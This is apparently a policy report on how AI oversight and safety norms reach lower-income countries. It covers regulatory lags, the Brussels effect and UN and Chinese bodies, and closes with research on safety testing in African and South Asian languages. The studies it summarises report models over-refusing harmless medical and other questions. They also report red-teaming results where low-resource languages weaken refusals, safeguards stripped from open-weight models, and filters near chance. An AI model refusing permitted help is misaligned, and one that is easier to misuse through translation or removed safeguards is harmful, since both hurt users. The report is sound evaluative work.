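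M-Pesa had 4 million users by September 2008, according to AFI's *Faciliter les transferts d'argent par téléphone mobile* (2024). Kenya's banks, which saw it as unfair competition, lobbied for stricter rules, and the finance minister ordered an audit. In January 2009 the treasury announced that M-Pesa had passed. The formal law, the *National Payment System Act* (Kenya Law, 2011), received assent in December 2011 but took effect only in March 2014. Detailed regulations followed that August, when Kenyans already had 26.2 million mobile money accounts and 59 percent of adults were active users, according to GSMA's *Kenya's new regulatory framework for e-money issuers*.

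Kenya's oversight lag was about six years if we count to the 2014 regulations, and close to zero if we count to the first real supervision. Supervision is the better endpoint for the safety of customers' deposits, because the central bank had staff who understood the product, regular access to its records and the power to withdraw its approval. For competition and consumer protection, it makes more sense to count to the regulations, which covered both more fully.

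Muthiora wrote for the GSMA, which represents mobile operators and naturally favors light regulation. Sources with less at stake describe the early years less favorably. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the sector "lacked clear regulation" at the time, and ITU's *Trends in Telecommunication Reform 2016* (2016) calls the approach "regulatory forbearance". There is no good estimate of what Kenyans lost to fraud and mistakes before 2014. The trust account protected customers if Safaricom went bankrupt, but not if a caller tricked them into sending money.

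The central bank used the same letter for Safaricom's competitors. Other countries could easily copy the approach, and Rwanda, Tanzania and, to a lesser extent, Uganda did something similar.

### What shortened the delay, and whether AI has it

Oversight came fastest for M-Pesa, which had a single supplier that needed permission. Safaricom, a Kenyan company with a telecoms licence, could not launch it nationally against the central bank's wishes. Petrol also passes through a limited number of refineries and importers. Used cars and falsified medicines reach buyers through thousands of small traders, and oversight of both has been much slower. Frontier AI also has few suppliers, but the important ones are abroad, and most countries don't require them to get a licence before offering a chatbot. A regulator has more control over local banks and hospitals that want to use AI, because it already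 licenses them. Open-weight models are more like used cars, since many people can bring them into a country without having to tell the government.

Safety features built into a product reach users even before their government is ready to inspect it. M-Pesa's payment limits worked from the first day, and unleaded petrol protects children whether or not anyone inspects the filling station. Hosted AI models have some built-in protection, as do many open-weight models until someone removes it. But developers can only build in protection against the dangers they have thought of, which may not include a hospital's old X-ray machine.

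International audits have helped governments find out what they lack, and publishing the results puts pressure on them to act. In ICAO's aviation audits, inspectors visit a country and check its regulators against standards the country has agreed to. AI has no comparable programme, and the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries covered only published arrangements. Aviation took 55 years to get from common standards to audits, and AI doesn't have common standards yet.

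Governments could ban leaded petrol without taking cars off the road because there was a good substitute. Whether AI has one depends on the problem. A ministry can order hospitals to replace a model that misreads X-rays if a better one costs about the same. But when an agency lets AI decide benefit claims with nobody checking, the safer alternative is trained staff, who cost far more and may be in short supply.

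Visible accidents led to the American medicines law and to ICAO's audits. The 1924 refinery deaths were also visible, but they didn't stop the sale of leaded petrol. The far larger harm was to people who breathed the fumes for years, and it looked like ordinary heart disease or a child doing badly at school. Many AI errors will be just as hard to see. If an AI assistant misses tuberculosis, the patient's family sees only a death from tuberculosis, and a person wrongly refused a loan may never learn that software made the decision. Some failures, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a bank, will be obvious, and governments will probably deal with those first.

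Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly because several conditions were present at once, so a full ranking would be a guess. But oversight clearly came faster where a government could stop the supplier than where it could only make requests.

### How well the comparison holds up

The usual delay is probably longer than these cases suggest. We know about them largely because an international body worked on the problem and kept records, and UNEP, WHO and ICAO were partly reporting on their own success. We have fewer dates for problems that never got such a campaign. Even with lead, UNEP says countries still need to act urgently on paint, batteries and household goods, years after most of them removed it from petrol.

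Broader data exist on the spread of regulators, though not on how well they work. *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín) records when 48 countries set up autonomous agencies in 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007, and examines how governments copy institutions from other countries and from other sectors at home. *The Diffusion of Regulatory Capitalism in Latin America* (Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2007) found that whether other countries had a regulator for a sector affected the chance that a government would create its own. AI agencies could spread in the same way once a few prominent countries have them.

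But governments may copy an agency without much interest in what it does. Gilardi (2005) studied independent regulators in Europe and concluded that their symbolic value mattered more to the governments that copied them than their functions did. If this was true in rich European countries, the founding date of an AI agency elsewhere will be a poor guide to when it can test a product or order a hospital to stop using it. ICAO's audits are another reason for caution, since West and Central African countries score more than twice as high on their laws as on getting safety problems fixed.

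AI also changes more after people start using it than any of the five technologies. A tablet has the same ingredients next year unless the manufacturer applies to change them. WHO reports that approving such changes used to take several years across all the countries concerned, and that with reliance most approvals come within six months. The provider of a hosted AI model may replace it twice in that time, and a borrowed review would then describe a product that is no longer on the market. For reliance to work with AI, the trusted regulator would have to test each new version and pass on the results within days, and the borrowing country would need someone to read them.

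Frequent change can also help safety, because the provider of a hosted model can correct a fault quickly if someone has noticed and reported it. By contrast, ICAO's auditors may wait years for a government to correct a fault, and a car with bad brakes stays on the road until its owner repairs it.

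## How do AI safety norms reach countries that do not build frontier models?

A bank in Nairobi may follow an AI safety practice because its software supplier built it in, a European client asked for it, Kenyan law requires it, or a lender made it a condition of a loan. A supplier's safeguards come with the product, while laws and international agreements usually take years. The quickest of these routes also do the least to help a country check AI for itself.

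### Safeguards that come with the product

Several leading developers have policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections a model needs before release. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A developer normally applies such a policy to a hosted model as a whole, so the same release decision covers customers in Lusaka and London. Zambia's government doesn't have to pass a law or even know that the policy exists. For many of the poorest countries, such policies are probably the main source of protection today.

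The weakness of this route is that the developer sets the terms. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves, but no outside party verifies those thresholds. A company could relax its policy without consulting any of the countries that rely on it. The route barely works for open-weight models, for which the UN panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none".

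These safeguards may not work equally well in every language. Even if they did, they would be safety practices without a safety norm behind them. For example, a clinic's chatbot may refuse to recommend drug doses even though the staff never decided that medical chatbots should refuse. If the clinic then switches to a cheaper product without the restriction, the staff have no reason to object.

### The Brussels effect

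Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the European Union's ability to shape business practice far outside its borders. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the draft EU AI Act and distinguished a *de facto* effect, where companies sell EU-compliant products in other countries, from a *de jure* effect, where other governments adopt similar rules.

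The de facto effect comes down to a company's costs. Once it has built a compliant product for Europe, it can sell that product everywhere or keep a second version for the rest of the world. It will tend to sell one version if

extra cost of complying outside the EU < cost of building and maintaining a second version

Building on Bradford's work, Siegmann and Anderljung list the conditions that make this likely. The EU market has to be large enough that companies won't leave it, and the EU's rules have to be competently written and stricter than other countries'. Customers have to keep buying even if compliance raises the price or removes a feature. Making a separate version for other markets also has to be expensive, as it is when a rule affects an early design choice and the company would have to develop the two versions separately from then on.

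They expected the effect for some of the products the draft called "high-risk", which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Medical devices and some systems for managing workers were among the most likely. Credit scoring and many government uses were less likely, because their markets tend to be regional. An X-ray assistant sold in Malawi might therefore come with the risk management and record-keeping that Europe requires, but a loan-scoring service built in Lagos or a benefits system built for one ministry probably wouldn't.

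A company that makes one version for Europe and another for the United States won't make a third for a market as small as Malawi. It has every reason to sell Malawians whichever version costs less, so Malawi gets European protections only if the cheaper version includes them.

Siegmann and Anderljung's conclusions are forecasts, and there has been little chance to test them. In July 2026, the UN panel still described the EU's serious-incident reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems as a future requirement.

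European rules can also reach a country through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examines the Act's consequences for organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and includes Egypt partly because of its established outsourcing industry. A firm in Cairo that processes insurance claims for a German company may have to meet its client's AI requirements regardless of Egyptian law. Such contracts do not protect Egyptians whose own insurer has no European business.

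Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure effect. A government may think the EU's law is a good model. The EU may promote its law in international negotiations, or reward countries that adopt it, for instance through trade rules. And if local companies already comply so they can sell to Europe, a matching law adds little to their costs. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Beijing effect" was less likely than a Brussels one, but that it could happen through Chinese companies' exports or among governments that share the Chinese Communist Party's regulatory goals. DeepSeek's popularity in Africa makes the export path more plausible than it was in 2022.

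### Why governments copy one another

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) studies the public lists that some governments keep of their own AI systems. It names the four mechanisms political scientists commonly use to explain how policies spread.

- *Learning*: a government adopts a rule because it has seen the rule work elsewhere.
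- *Competition*: it changes its rules to keep up with countries that want the same investors or customers.
- *Coercion*: a stronger state or a lender makes the rule a condition of something the government needs.
- *Emulation*: it adopts the rule because officials and professionals have come to see it as what a modern government does.

The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument but found only limited evidence on whether they work in practice, so much of the early copying is probably emulation rather than learning from results. Gilardi found with European regulators that emulation can produce an agency that matters more as a symbol than for what it does.

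Two similar laws don't prove that either government copied the other, since both may have faced the same problem or drawn on the same widely used principles. According to the registers study, identifying how a law spread takes evidence of contact, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or shared professional networks. Few accounts of the EU's influence on AI laws in poorer countries provide such evidence.

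Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes how a norm spreads in three stages. First, committed people persuade a few governments to adopt it. After a tipping point, it cascades as other governments join to protect their reputation. Finally, people internalise it and follow it without much thought. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, though they based this on only a few cases.

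The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using evidence up to September 2025.

| What the government has | Countries | Share of the 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Some commitment to responsible AI | 126 | 93% |
| Action on AI literacy | 106 | 79% |
| Protection for workers | 39 | 29% |
| An independent oversight body | 28 | 21% |

Almost every government now accepts that it should have some policy on AI. Well under a third have independent oversight, and slightly fewer have protections for workers. Promises and training courses spread first, perhaps because they cost little and nobody lobbies against them.

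### Which countries have passed AI laws?

Binding rules are much rarer in the Global South than in the North. When a country had an active framework in a policy area that Adams and colleagues reviewed, it was binding 22 percent of the time in the South and 58 percent in the North. The EU's AI Act alone accounts for about two thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the index's two editions. Most of the new binding protection up to September 2025 was therefore inside the EU, and at most about a third could have come from other governments copying the Act.

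The countries that have passed broad AI laws are mostly middle-income:

- **Peru** (upper-middle income) passed a law in 2023 and issued detailed regulations in September 2025. Like the EU's Act, they prohibit some uses of AI and put extra duties on high-risk ones. But the law's stated purpose is to promote AI for economic and social development.
- **Kazakhstan** (upper-middle income) passed its law in November 2025. It also regulates AI systems according to risk, and it provides for a national AI platform on which developers can build and test products.
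- **Viet Nam** passed its law in December 2025, while it was still a lower-middle-income country, and it took effect in March 2026. It combines risk categories with state support for the domestic AI industry.
- **Kyrgyzstan** (lower-middle income) included rules on AI in a wider Digital Code in 2025.

Other countries have taken a different approach or moved more slowly. India published voluntary guidelines in November 2025 and decided that existing laws were enough for now. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) presents Brazil's approach as a rights-based alternative from the Global South. It also says South Africa's draft policy follows the African Union's priorities, such as digital sovereignty and economic empowerment, instead of imitating the EU or the United States. In the meantime, South Africa's general data-protection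 law covers personal data whether or not the company processing it uses AI.

Governments have thus borrowed the idea of sorting AI by risk and added much more industrial policy than the European law contains. This makes sense for a country that worries more about missing out on AI than about having too much of it, but it can also put one ministry in charge of both promoting and restraining AI.

Critics of the Brussels effect doubt that rules borrowed from the EU suit the countries that adopt them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reviews their concerns, many of which began with data-protection laws modelled on Europe's. Poorer countries have different social norms and economies and less capacity to enforce such laws, and most had no part in drafting the originals. For example, a law that requires independent experts to assess high-risk systems can work only if the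 country has such experts.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

One of the two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 is a scientific panel. Its 40 members, who include researchers from Ethiopia, Uganda, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, don't represent their governments. The panel assesses evidence without recommending policies, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations. Ministries with no AI specialists can use its work for free, which should make it easier for them to learn about AI. But the panel can't inspect a model or compel a company to hand over test results.

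The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that more than 4,200 participants came from nearly 170 states. By contrast, an earlier UN count cited by the UN panel found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

The countries that attended the dialogue didn't agree on what the norms should be. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan's. Participants repeatedly raised access to AI and the ability to set conditions on that access. According to EJIL: Talk!, the dialogue could produce commitments on this subject. The dialogue's next session is in New York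 in May 2027. Nobody at the UN is discussing a binding treaty on AI, according to the law professor Magliveras (2026).

### Government testing bodies

In November 2024 the United States brought together the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced models. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes the network's work as joint testing of frontier models and cooperation on safety evaluation. Joint testing could spread practical skills that a declaration cannot, because an engineer who has helped run a test can run it again at home. But few lower-income countries could benefit, and Kenya was the only one among the founding members. The UN panel calls the existing forums, including this network, partial and ad hoc. It says that national and regional safety institutes, and temporary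 placements of technical experts with regulators, may help countries build capacity.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. It had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August, 13 of them African, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique and Tanzania. India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Egypt are not on the list.

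The agreement covers wider access to AI, help with building skills, and shared responses to risk. The most important clause for the spread of norms gives the organisation the job of aligning and coordinating AI governance rules and technical standards. A standard on how to test a medical model, for example, could reach dozens of health ministries at once. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, says it is unclear whether members will shape such standards together or end up adopting China's. Europe has its own standards to promote, but the question is fair, since SESEC also notes that most members have limited technical capabilities.

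The agreement gives WAICO a council and a secretariat but no inspectors. Magliveras points out that the agreement comes into force after only three ratifications, so WAICO could start work with very few members. The council tries to decide by consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote of the members present, with a quorum of two thirds of the membership. If all 38 countries ratify, 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision. Companies may contribute money with the council's approval, provided this doesn't distort the organisation's aims, so a developer could help fund the body that coordinates standards for its products.

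### Conditions on purchases and loans

Governments are large buyers of AI, and a buyer can ask for things that the law doesn't require. A health ministry could refuse to pay for an X-ray assistant until the supplier has tested it on local patients and agreed to share its error records. A development bank could make the same demands before it lends the money. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment in poorer countries, already sets similar conditions for medicines. It generally funds only those that WHO or a trusted regulator has approved, so manufacturers that want those sales have to meet the standard even where the local regulator is weak.

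Nothing on that scale exists for AI. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues that weak auditing in the Global South is at root a funding problem. Skills develop where somebody pays for them, and at present nobody there is required or paid to check deployed AI systems. The Eticas Foundation, which published the paper, works on auditing algorithms and would probably welcome more such funding, but the argument fits the medicines case well.

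Purchasing conditions could also work sooner than a new law. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme writes that AI tends to enter governments through many small decisions about software, suppliers and contracts. A government can insist on a test before signing each of those contracts. A small ministry may have too little bargaining power to change a large developer's standard terms, but several ministries buying together would have more. Lenders' conditions tend to reflect the lenders' own concerns and may lapse when the project ends.

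### Does competition for investment weaken the rules?

In theory, a government that wants a data centre or a developer's regional office may keep its AI rules light for fear that the investor will choose a neighbour. If neighbouring governments all do this, they end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

Direct evidence of this in lower-income countries is scarce. The low share of binding rules in the South is consistent with it, but a shortage of lawyers and inspectors would have the same result. In another foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that these governments have the ideas and the legal skill but lack bargaining power over technologies they depend on and can't yet replace. If he is right, a government would hesitate to regulate even with no rival competing for the investment. To tell these explanations apart,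 researchers would need cases in which a government softened a draft after an investor objected or a neighbour offered easier terms.

Lokshin found that buyers of computing power want stable rules and enforceable data protection. Competition for these buyers may therefore push governments to offer faster building permits and tax breaks while strengthening the protections that foreign customers care about. Those customers have much less reason to care whether a Kenyan can appeal against a loan decision, so that kind of protection seems most likely to be weakened.

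### Whose priorities are the norms?

Supporters of common norms for frontier AI say these norms protect everyone, because the worst harms would cross borders. According to the United Nations, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said at the launch of its report that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel says the Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer resources to withstand and repair the damage. If developers test their models for hacking ability before release, a bank in Dhaka gains at least as much as one in Frankfurt, and probably more.

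Critics reply that these norms address rich countries' worries and neglect harms that people elsewhere already face. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about harm to people. They also find that governments invest in AI skills while neglecting workers' rights. Dhar gives the example of people who label medical images to train AI. Software monitors them and pays them by the task, and local law may set no minimum pay. A developer could pass every test for dangerous capabilities without improving these workers' conditions. Some governments have acted on such problems. Uruguay, a high-income country in the Global South, gave platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them.

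The critics don't all want the same thing. Many governments in the South ask mainly for access to AI, while the index calls for enforceable rights for workers and the public, sometimes against those same governments. The Group of 77's silence on human rights in Geneva shows how far apart the two positions can be. Even a norm that a southern government chose freely could leave the image labellers unprotected.

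The two agendas also apply mostly to different people. Testing for dangerous capabilities is the responsibility of a few companies, chiefly American and Chinese, and costs Malawi almost nothing. Rules on pay, loans or hospital errors apply to employers and institutions inside the country. The two agendas compete mainly for the time of officials and diplomats, which is very limited in a government with two or three people working on AI. Some measures would serve both. For example, an office that collects reports of AI incidents could record both missed tuberculosis cases and AI-assisted attacks on banks.

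### Do UN efforts entrench the largest companies?

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, sees a contradiction in the UN's position. The panel warns that a few companies control advanced AI, yet it also favours spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which would make those countries customers of the same companies. Even a locally owned data centre may run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil's main example is the UN Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI. If technology companies contribute computing time, models and training instead of cash, the fund could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce.

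The panel's report says that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. But countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity also risk losing their influence over standards, so staying out of AI doesn't give them control either. The report adds that developing AI may now take coalitions of countries or other large players that pool their money, computing power and talent. It also says that the developer of an open-weight model can't revoke a country's access to it. People in lower-income countries are already adopting AI without waiting for the UN. Refusing the fund would leave them using the same foreign products, with less money available to check those products.

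McNeil's warning is strongest on the kind of help offered. The panel says, for example, that computing credits and preferential access to companies' models may help local developers, but this help would also tie the developers more closely to particular suppliers. Funding a regional testing institute would avoid that problem, provided the institute was free to publish unfavourable results about its donors' products.

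## Do built-in safeguards protect users in lower-income countries equally well?

The best of the newest models refuse harmful requests in Swahili or Hausa almost as often as in English. Smaller and older models often protect speakers of these languages much less well than English speakers, and most models misunderstand them more often. Many of the poorest countries depend on built-in safeguards, yet developers test them almost entirely in English, according to *LSR* (2026), which presents a safety test for Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo.

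### Why a safeguard can weaken in another language

Developers build safeguards into a model largely by training it on harmful requests paired with answers that people have rated, so that it learns to produce the kind of answer the raters preferred. Some developers also run a separate filter, often a smaller model, that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Most of the training examples are in English, and developers rely on the training to carry over to other languages.

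Built-in safeguards often carry over only partly to lower-income countries. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that built-in safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text for training. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) and found several causes. A model trained on little Hausa text, for example, may not detect a harmful request in Hausa. Few Hausa speakers have rated answers, so the training data also contains few examples of good refusals in the language.

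Hiring more raters may not be enough. For *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated one set of safety examples into several languages and trained a model on each version. Training in a high-resource language reduced harmful answers, but training in a low-resource one brought little or no improvement. Safety training in a language probably does little good unless the model is already fairly capable in that language.

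Testers also miss harms they have never come across. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests from a standard English test around African places and institutions, such as Uganda's school exams. With both versions in English, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3 percent of the original requests and 23 percent of the rewritten ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, the rates were 2 and 11 percent. The rewritten requests contain more detail, so the two sets aren't exactly equivalent. But a user in Kampala could evidently get weaker protection even when writing in perfect English.

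### The joint test by government bodies

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) announced a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, and teams from other network members, including Kenya, judged the answers in languages they knew. Vij, Chua and colleagues give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

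The teams counted an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Both models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages.

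In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same type of harm. A Kenyan buyer's choice of model could therefore matter more than its customers' language. The Kenyan team also found that some answers repeated the question, switched to English, or gave part of a harmful instruction before refusing.

These results are only indicative because Singapore ran most tests only once, few people judged each language, and both models were already available by February 2025. The test included no closed models, so it can't show whether they protect users better.

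### Results for African and South Asian languages

Akinode and colleagues tested both kinds of model with the same harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that were *unsafe* (the model complied) and *off-target* (the model neither helped nor refused, usually because it had misunderstood). The remaining answers were refusals. The figures for African languages are averages for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

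| Model | Weights | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 16.5 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 2.1 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 10.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 13.9 | 32.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
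| Qwen 3.5 27B | Open | 5.4 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 15.4 | 16.6 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Open | 11.4 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 17.1 | 21.9 | 3.8 | 18.0 |

Across all 16 models tested, about 17 percent of answers in African languages were unsafe, compared with 16 percent in English. But the refusal rate dropped from 78 percent in English to about 63 percent in African languages, and off-target answers made up most of the difference.

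Small differences in the table mean little, because another AI model, GPT-4.1, sorted the answers. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4.1 80 percent of the time in Swahili but only 57 percent in Amharic. The table's rates are also for deliberately harmful requests, some of which Akinode and colleagues selected for being hard to refuse, so they don't show how often ordinary users get a dangerous answer.

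*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Bengali, Urdu and Nepali. The researchers wrote 500 prompts about caste, religion, health, politics and other subjects, a quarter of them harmless, and native speakers translated them. About 19 percent of all answers were unsafe, but the share varied widely by model: 1 percent for Grok-3, 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 21 percent for GPT-4o Mini, and nearly 50 percent for Qwen 1.5, a small and old open-weight model.

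### Has the gap narrowed?

The first warnings came in 2023, when *All Languages Matter* reported that four widely used models gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, another study that year found that GPT-4's failure rate on harmful requests was 79 percent in low-resource languages and below 15 percent in high-resource ones.

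The gap has narrowed a good deal in the best models since then. In the tests by Akinode and colleagues, GPT-3.5 refused 56 percent of the harmful requests in English but only 18 percent in African languages. GPT-4o refused 79 and 61 percent, and GPT-5.2 refused 91 and 83 percent. The gap fell from 38 percentage points to 8. GPT-5.2 was still about 1.6 times as likely to give an unsafe answer in an African language as in English, though both rates were low.

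Results from October 2026 look better still for one model. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful and harmless requests about local situations, written in ten African languages, and used an AI judge to score how well each model handled the risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in African languages and 98.8 in English, though the judge was another OpenAI model and may have favoured Luna. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 in African languages and 87.8 in English.

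Neither test covers the smaller languages. Akinode and colleagues tested languages that each have more than 10 million speakers, and left out extremely low-resource ones because models understand them too poorly to test properly. Someone who speaks only an extremely low-resource language may be little better protected than a Hausa speaker was in 2023.

### Misunderstanding can look like safety

According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused no requests in Yoruba. But in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, another open-weight model, refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa. Both results largely reflect poor understanding of the language rather than how cautious the models are.

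The difference probably comes from how the researchers classified garbled answers. In the Hausa test, the judge could label an answer only safe or unsafe, so garbled, unhelpful replies counted as refusals. The judge rated 96 percent of Qwen's refusals as low-quality Hausa. On harmless questions, the model scored only 26 percent for helpfulness, even with half credit for partial answers.

Garbled answers may prevent some misuse, but they are an unreliable safeguard because a model that learns more of a language also becomes better able to carry out harmful requests in it. On requests written for African settings, off-target answers in Amharic fell from 50 percent with Grok-3 to 27 percent with Grok-4.3, but unsafe answers rose from 13 to 18 percent. A ministry that switches to a model with better Amharic should therefore test the new model's safety, even if the old one passed.

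### Harmless questions that models refuse

Excessive caution can harm users too. A nurse who asks in Punjabi what dose of a medicine is dangerous needs an answer, and a clinic without a pharmacist may have no one else to ask. In the tests by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, models refused between 4 and 9 percent of harmless prompts. The worst case was Mistral 7B in Punjabi, at 62 percent. Across all 12 languages, 46 percent of the same model's answers were unsafe, so its users got little protection despite the refusals.

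Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this cost more carefully. They compared four open-weight models with copies from which the refusal behaviour had been removed, using harmless questions that sounded sensitive. An AI judge then picked the more helpful answer in each pair. The measure is

extra cost in a language = P(judge prefers the copy without safeguards, in that language) − P(the same, in English)

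Yoon and colleagues compared two versions of the same model, with and without safety training, to separate the effect of that training from the model's general weakness in a language. Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in the five languages they tested, which included Arabic and Vietnamese, than in English. In several cases it also prevented fewer harmful answers than it did in English. Much of the lost help came from answers with fewer practical steps and less detail, rather than from refusals. The study tested no African or South Asian languages, in which models are generally weaker.

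More safety training can make the problem worse, and none of the versions of Qwen2.5-7B that the Hausa team trained was safe, helpful and fluent at once. Training on 3,000 examples that Hausa speakers had corrected made the model's refusals more fluent, but it also raised the share of harmless questions it refused from 9.6 percent to 40.5 percent. Adding 7,000 machine-translated examples lowered that share to 24.5 percent. A second kind of training lowered it to 11 percent, but then nearly all of the model's refusals of harmful requests were in poor Hausa again.

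### Cheaper and older models

Organisations with small budgets have good reasons to choose a cheaper model or keep an old one. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs less than Claude Opus 4.8, and in English it looks only slightly less safe, with 14 percent of its answers unsafe compared with 11 percent for Opus. In African languages, the shares are 33 percent for Haiku and 7.5 percent for Opus. When harmful requests were translated directly into Yoruba, Haiku's unsafe share rose to 58 percent, from 2 percent for the same requests in English.

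Azime and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's open-weight Gemma 4. The large version scored 87.5 for safety in English and the small one 82.2, but in African languages they scored 68.5 and 46.3. A buyer who compares the two using their English safety results would therefore miss most of the cheaper model's safety shortfall in African languages.

Cheaper models can still protect users well. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, understood Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and rarely gave unsafe answers in either. Haiku 4.5 is also older than Opus 4.8, which may explain part of the difference between them.

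It is unclear how many people in lower-income countries rely on the weaker models, and Microsoft's usage estimates don't break usage down by model. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, but that lag matters less here than the fact that an organisation may keep its first model for years.

### Open-weight and hosted models

Neither open-weight nor closed models are consistently safer as released. When the figures from Akinode and colleagues are averaged, the six open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 15 percent of requests in African languages, compared with 8 percent for five recent closed models (GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8). But the open-weight Qwen 3.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.2, and the closed Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than every open-weight model. The comparison also leaves out the largest open-weight models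 of 2026, such as Kimi K3.

Hosted models are more likely than downloaded ones to keep their safeguards after release. Yoon and colleagues used copies of models that had been stripped of their refusals, which shows that anyone with the right skills can do this to a downloaded model. Even well-meant changes can weaken safeguards. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes research in which teaching a model a new language, using only harmless text, made it less safe. A team in Kano that improves a model's Hausa could make it less safe without noticing.

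The provider of a hosted model can also watch for misuse, but this may work less well in languages that its safety filters handle poorly. Azime and colleagues tested several publicly available filters on African-language requests, about half of them harmful. Nearly half of the filters scored 53 out of 100 or less, close to what guessing would achieve. Some missed harmful requests, and others flagged harmless ones. Providers may use better filters of their own.

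Open weights let local teams fix problems that a distant developer neglected. A version of Qwen3.5 4B adapted to African languages scored 50.6 for safety in those languages, compared with 36.0 for the standard version. Its safety score in English fell from 78.0 to 70.0, which is a reasonable trade for a clinic whose patients speak Hausa. Azime and colleagues also built a filter with 270 million parameters that performed about as well on African languages as models up to 30 times its size. A small organisation could afford to run this filter and could attach it to someone else's model.

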